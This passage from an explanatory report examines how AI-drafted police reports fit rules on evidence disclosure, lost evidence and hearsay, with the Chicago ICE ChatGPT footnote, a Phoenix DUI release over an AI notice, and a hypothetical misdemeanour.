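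Ferguson's argument remains a prediction about how courts will behave. The Manchester trial measured how long reports took, and the experiment with 92 supervisors measured how good the reports seemed. Neither study tracked whether reports led to charges, jail or pleas.

### A first draft under the rules of evidence

Stanley asked in 2024 whether the duty under Brady v. Maryland to disclose evidence favourable to the defence covers the software's first draft. Under later Supreme Court decisions, a conviction is at risk if police or prosecutors had such evidence but did not disclose it, and there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

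Suppose prosecutors charge Cole with assaulting Hale. In the software's draft, Hale denied the assault, and Ruiz corrected the sentence to record that Hale said nothing. The draft seems to help Cole, but the recording shows that it is wrong, and a court would probably decide that the draft made no difference once the defence had the recording. A draft is more useful to the defence when the officer left a damaging mistake in place, because it shows that the software made the mistake and the officer missed it.

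Possession is simpler to establish, because prosecutors are responsible for favourable evidence that the police hold. A draft in the department's Axon account would count as in the prosecution's possession even if no prosecutor had opened it. Axon's standing instructions to the model are a harder case, because a vendor is not usually part of the prosecution. Green expects disputes over the software's accuracy record and training data, which vendors regard as trade secrets. A defence lawyer might need a subpoena to get them.

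The constitutional duty to disclose is weakest before a guilty plea, when Ferguson's worry is greatest. In United States v. Ruiz (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a defendant pleads guilty, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over evidence that merely undermines a witness. A draft showing that the invented Officer Ruiz (no relation to the case) is a careless reader is evidence of that kind. Some state rules require more, but a defendant who relies on the federal Constitution may plead guilty without seeing the draft.

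Resch advises lawyers to treat missing drafts and logs as lost evidence and ask judges to exclude the report or tell jurors to assume that the missing material would have hurt the prosecution. But the Supreme Court held in Arizona v. Youngblood (1988) that if lost evidence was only potentially useful, the defendant must show that the police acted in bad faith. A department that never switched on draft storage can say that it kept the vendor's default. A lawyer could quote the Axon manager who wanted to spare customers "disclosure headaches", but that is evidence of Axon's motive, not the department's. Some state courts require less than bad faith, and a lawyer in California could point out that the law required the agency to keep the draft.

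The defence can also seek drafts under the rules on a witness's earlier statements. In federal court, it can demand these statements once the witness has testified for the prosecution, and many states require them sooner. The federal rule covers a written statement that the witness made and signed, or otherwise adopted or approved. Ruiz adopted the final report by signing it but declined to adopt the sentences deleted from the draft, so the rule probably doesn't cover the changes a lawyer would most like to see. It might well cover the notes Ruiz typed or dictated, which are Ruiz's own words, but Draft One doesn't keep them.

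Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so text that a model composed may not be hearsay. A lawyer could still try to exclude it as unreliable, and Resch suggests judging it by the standards for expert evidence. The draft also repeats what people said. If prosecutors wanted to prove that Cole admitted something, they would play the recording or ask Ruiz. A defence lawyer who offers the draft only to show what the software wrote avoids the hearsay problem, because the lawyer isn't claiming that the draft is true.

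Hearsay rules generally keep an officer's report from being used against the defendant at a criminal trial. They mostly don't apply when a judge considers probable cause, bail or a sentence, so a draft's wording can affect those decisions without anyone testifying to it. Judges still have to treat defendants fairly at those stages. In September 2026 Arizona's Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in a manslaughter case because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the dead victim speaking.

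Excluding a document may not stop it from affecting the verdict. More than 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales end in the magistrates' courts, where the same people decide what evidence to allow and whether the defendant is guilty. Calder and colleagues note that evidence the magistrates have ruled out could still influence them.

### A footnote in Chicago

A body camera recorded an immigration agent using ChatGPT to write a report. Ellis (2025), a federal judge in Chicago, described the recording in a footnote to a November 20, 2025 opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. The case concerned whether agents had used unlawful force against protesters, journalists and clergy during an immigration crackdown. In the clip, the agent gives ChatGPT several images and a brief sentence about an encounter and asks it to compile a narrative.

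Ellis wrote that if agents were creating force reports this way, the practice further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". The judge had found many inaccuracies by comparing the reports with footage, much of which the government had chosen to show the court.

| What agents reported | What Ellis saw on video |
|---|---|
| Protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" on September 26 | Protesters simply standing there when agents first used force |
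| A crowd threw objects "without provocation" on September 19 | Objects thrown after agents had fired tear gas and pepper balls |
| A cyclist threw a bike at agents in Albany Park | Agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside |

The errors in the reports carried over into a sworn declaration. A government witness who had seldom been in the field based much of the declaration on the reports, and Ellis refused to rely on its general claims. A judge without the footage might have treated the declaration as independent support for the reports.

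The footnote is weaker evidence about AI than some headlines suggested. Ellis identified one agent using ChatGPT and did not link that narrative to any of the false accounts. People also gave false accounts without software. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief leading the operation, admitted after repeated denials that no one had thrown a rock at him before tear gas was first used. The footage could show that a report was wrong, but not whether a model or an agent had introduced the error. To determine that, Ellis would have needed the prompt, the images and ChatGPT's answer.

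Ellis also learned of the chatbot only because the camera was on. *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'* (Lauer, 2025) quotes Ian Adams, the criminologist who ran the Manchester trial, calling the method "a nightmare scenario". Courts judge force by what the particular officer perceived, and a model given one sentence and a few pictures has to invent most of that. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project added that an agent who used the public version of ChatGPT probably did not realise that uploading the images meant losing control of them.

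The opinion has no force as precedent. The plaintiffs asked to drop the case after the operation wound down, and the appeals court vacated the injunction in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reports that the majority called the injunction "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect". Those objections concern the order's scope, not the comparison of reports with video.

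### A release in Phoenix

In a later case, a court acted on the notice itself. Shortly after midnight on October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The trooper reported a speed of about 100 mph, a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo, a company whose software rates officers' professionalism, had provided AI assistance with the report.

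Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the driver at the first hearing. Fenzel could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations "in whole or in part" and so could not find probable cause, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The prosecution could still go ahead. The driver then missed a court date on November 12, according to Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026).

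Nobody had shown that any of the trooper's facts were wrong. According to the notice, they came solely from the officer's account, which suggests the software had tidied a dictated or typed narrative. Raul Garcia, who represents the state police, told ABC News that the trooper remains the author and must check each draft against the footage, and that a supervisor must review it. A judge who accepts sworn statements full of stock phrases could reasonably have accepted this one. But the notice disclosed that software had been involved without identifying the words it had supplied, and Fenzel had no draft to compare with the final version.

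California's required notice has the same gap. It states that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part", which leaves open almost the same question that Fenzel could not resolve. But California agencies must also keep the first draft, so a prosecutor could in principle answer it. That may still be difficult at a first hearing, when the prosecutor may have had the case for only a few hours.

The Phoenix ruling could also discourage honesty, because the same words would probably have been enough if the trooper had left out the notice. Arizona was not among the states that Stateline found in June to have laws on AI reports, and a department free to choose might drop the notice, as Lafayette and Fort Collins did for other reasons. A state that wants judges to question AI-assisted reports therefore needs to require the notice everywhere, so that judges don't question only the reports of officers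 who volunteer it.

Maricopa County's prosecutors responded by trying to improve the notice. *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (Focal News, 2026) reports that they sent police agencies proposed wording after a commissioner found too little information about AI's role in two cases, one of them a domestic violence arrest in Gilbert. The guidance became public in late November through an email that a local television station obtained, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026).

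Other prosecutors have chosen differently. King County prosecutors refuse AI-assisted narratives, and Green quotes Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor in Minneapolis, as saying that police assured her they would not use AI for reports. Santa Clara County's district attorney suggested a notice before Axon had finished building one. A notice would help more than a bare label if it stated whether the software worked from the recording or from the officer's dictation, which parts the officer added, and where the first draft is.

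### One misdemeanour, with and without a rule

Suppose Ruiz's visit to the flat had ended in an arrest. Ruiz sees the hole in the kitchen door, Hale points at Cole, and Ruiz arrests Cole for damaging the landlord's property, a misdemeanour. The department has lifted Axon's default block on drafting reports for arrests. On the recording, Ruiz asks, "You understand that's criminal damage?" and Cole answers, "Yeah." The software writes, "Cole acknowledged damaging the door." Ruiz skims the draft and leaves the sentence in. EFF has asked whether software would treat this sort of "yeah" as a confession.

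The table shows when Cole's lawyer would find out about the draft. The timings are illustrative.

| Stage | No disclosure rule | Notice and stored draft, as in California |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing, day 2 | The lawyer reads about an admission and has no sign of AI | The lawyer reads the notice and can question the basis for the arrest |
| Plea offer, day 14 | The lawyer has no particular reason to ask for a draft | The lawyer can ask for the draft and recording before advising Cole |
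| Preparation for trial, day 60 | The lawyer learns of the AI only by asking, or by finding a log entry | The lawyer can compare the two texts and prepare questions |
| Trial, day 120 | Ruiz may reveal it when asked who wrote the sentence, perhaps after the draft is gone | The lawyer can confront Ruiz with the draft |

Without a rule, the case will probably end in a plea deal. The prosecutor offers a small fine and no jail, Cole has apparently confessed, a trial would mean more days off work, and the lawyer has dozens of other clients. If three in every hundred such cases went to trial, a mistake that came out only when a lawyer questioned the officer at trial would stay hidden in the other 97. The lawyer could discover the misunderstanding earlier by playing the recording, but would have less reason to doubt a sentence that appeared to be Ruiz's own.

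The notice gives the lawyer a reason to ask for the stored draft. Its sentence about the admission is identical to the one in the signed report, so the lawyer can argue that Ruiz never independently described an admission. The recording then shows what question Cole was answering. At trial, the lawyer could use Resch's suggested questions about how long Ruiz spent comparing the draft with the recording and what discrepancies Ruiz found. This evidence is most useful before trial, when the lawyer can call the prosecutor and ask for the admission to be withdrawn.

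That might not clear Cole, because Hale did point and the camera may have caught it. But without the admission, the prosecutor has a frightened witness's gesture instead of a confession, and may offer better terms or drop the charge.

Under California's rule, the lawyer still has to ask for the draft. A model statute from the Policing Project, which Resch describes, would go further and require police to tell both the prosecutor and the person under investigation that they had used AI. This would matter most to a defendant without a lawyer. The federal Constitution guarantees a free lawyer in a misdemeanour case only if the court imposes a jail sentence, so in some states Cole might have to decide without a lawyer whether to accept the offer of a fine. Cole would then have to work out from a notice about AI use that the word "yeah" had been turned into a confession.
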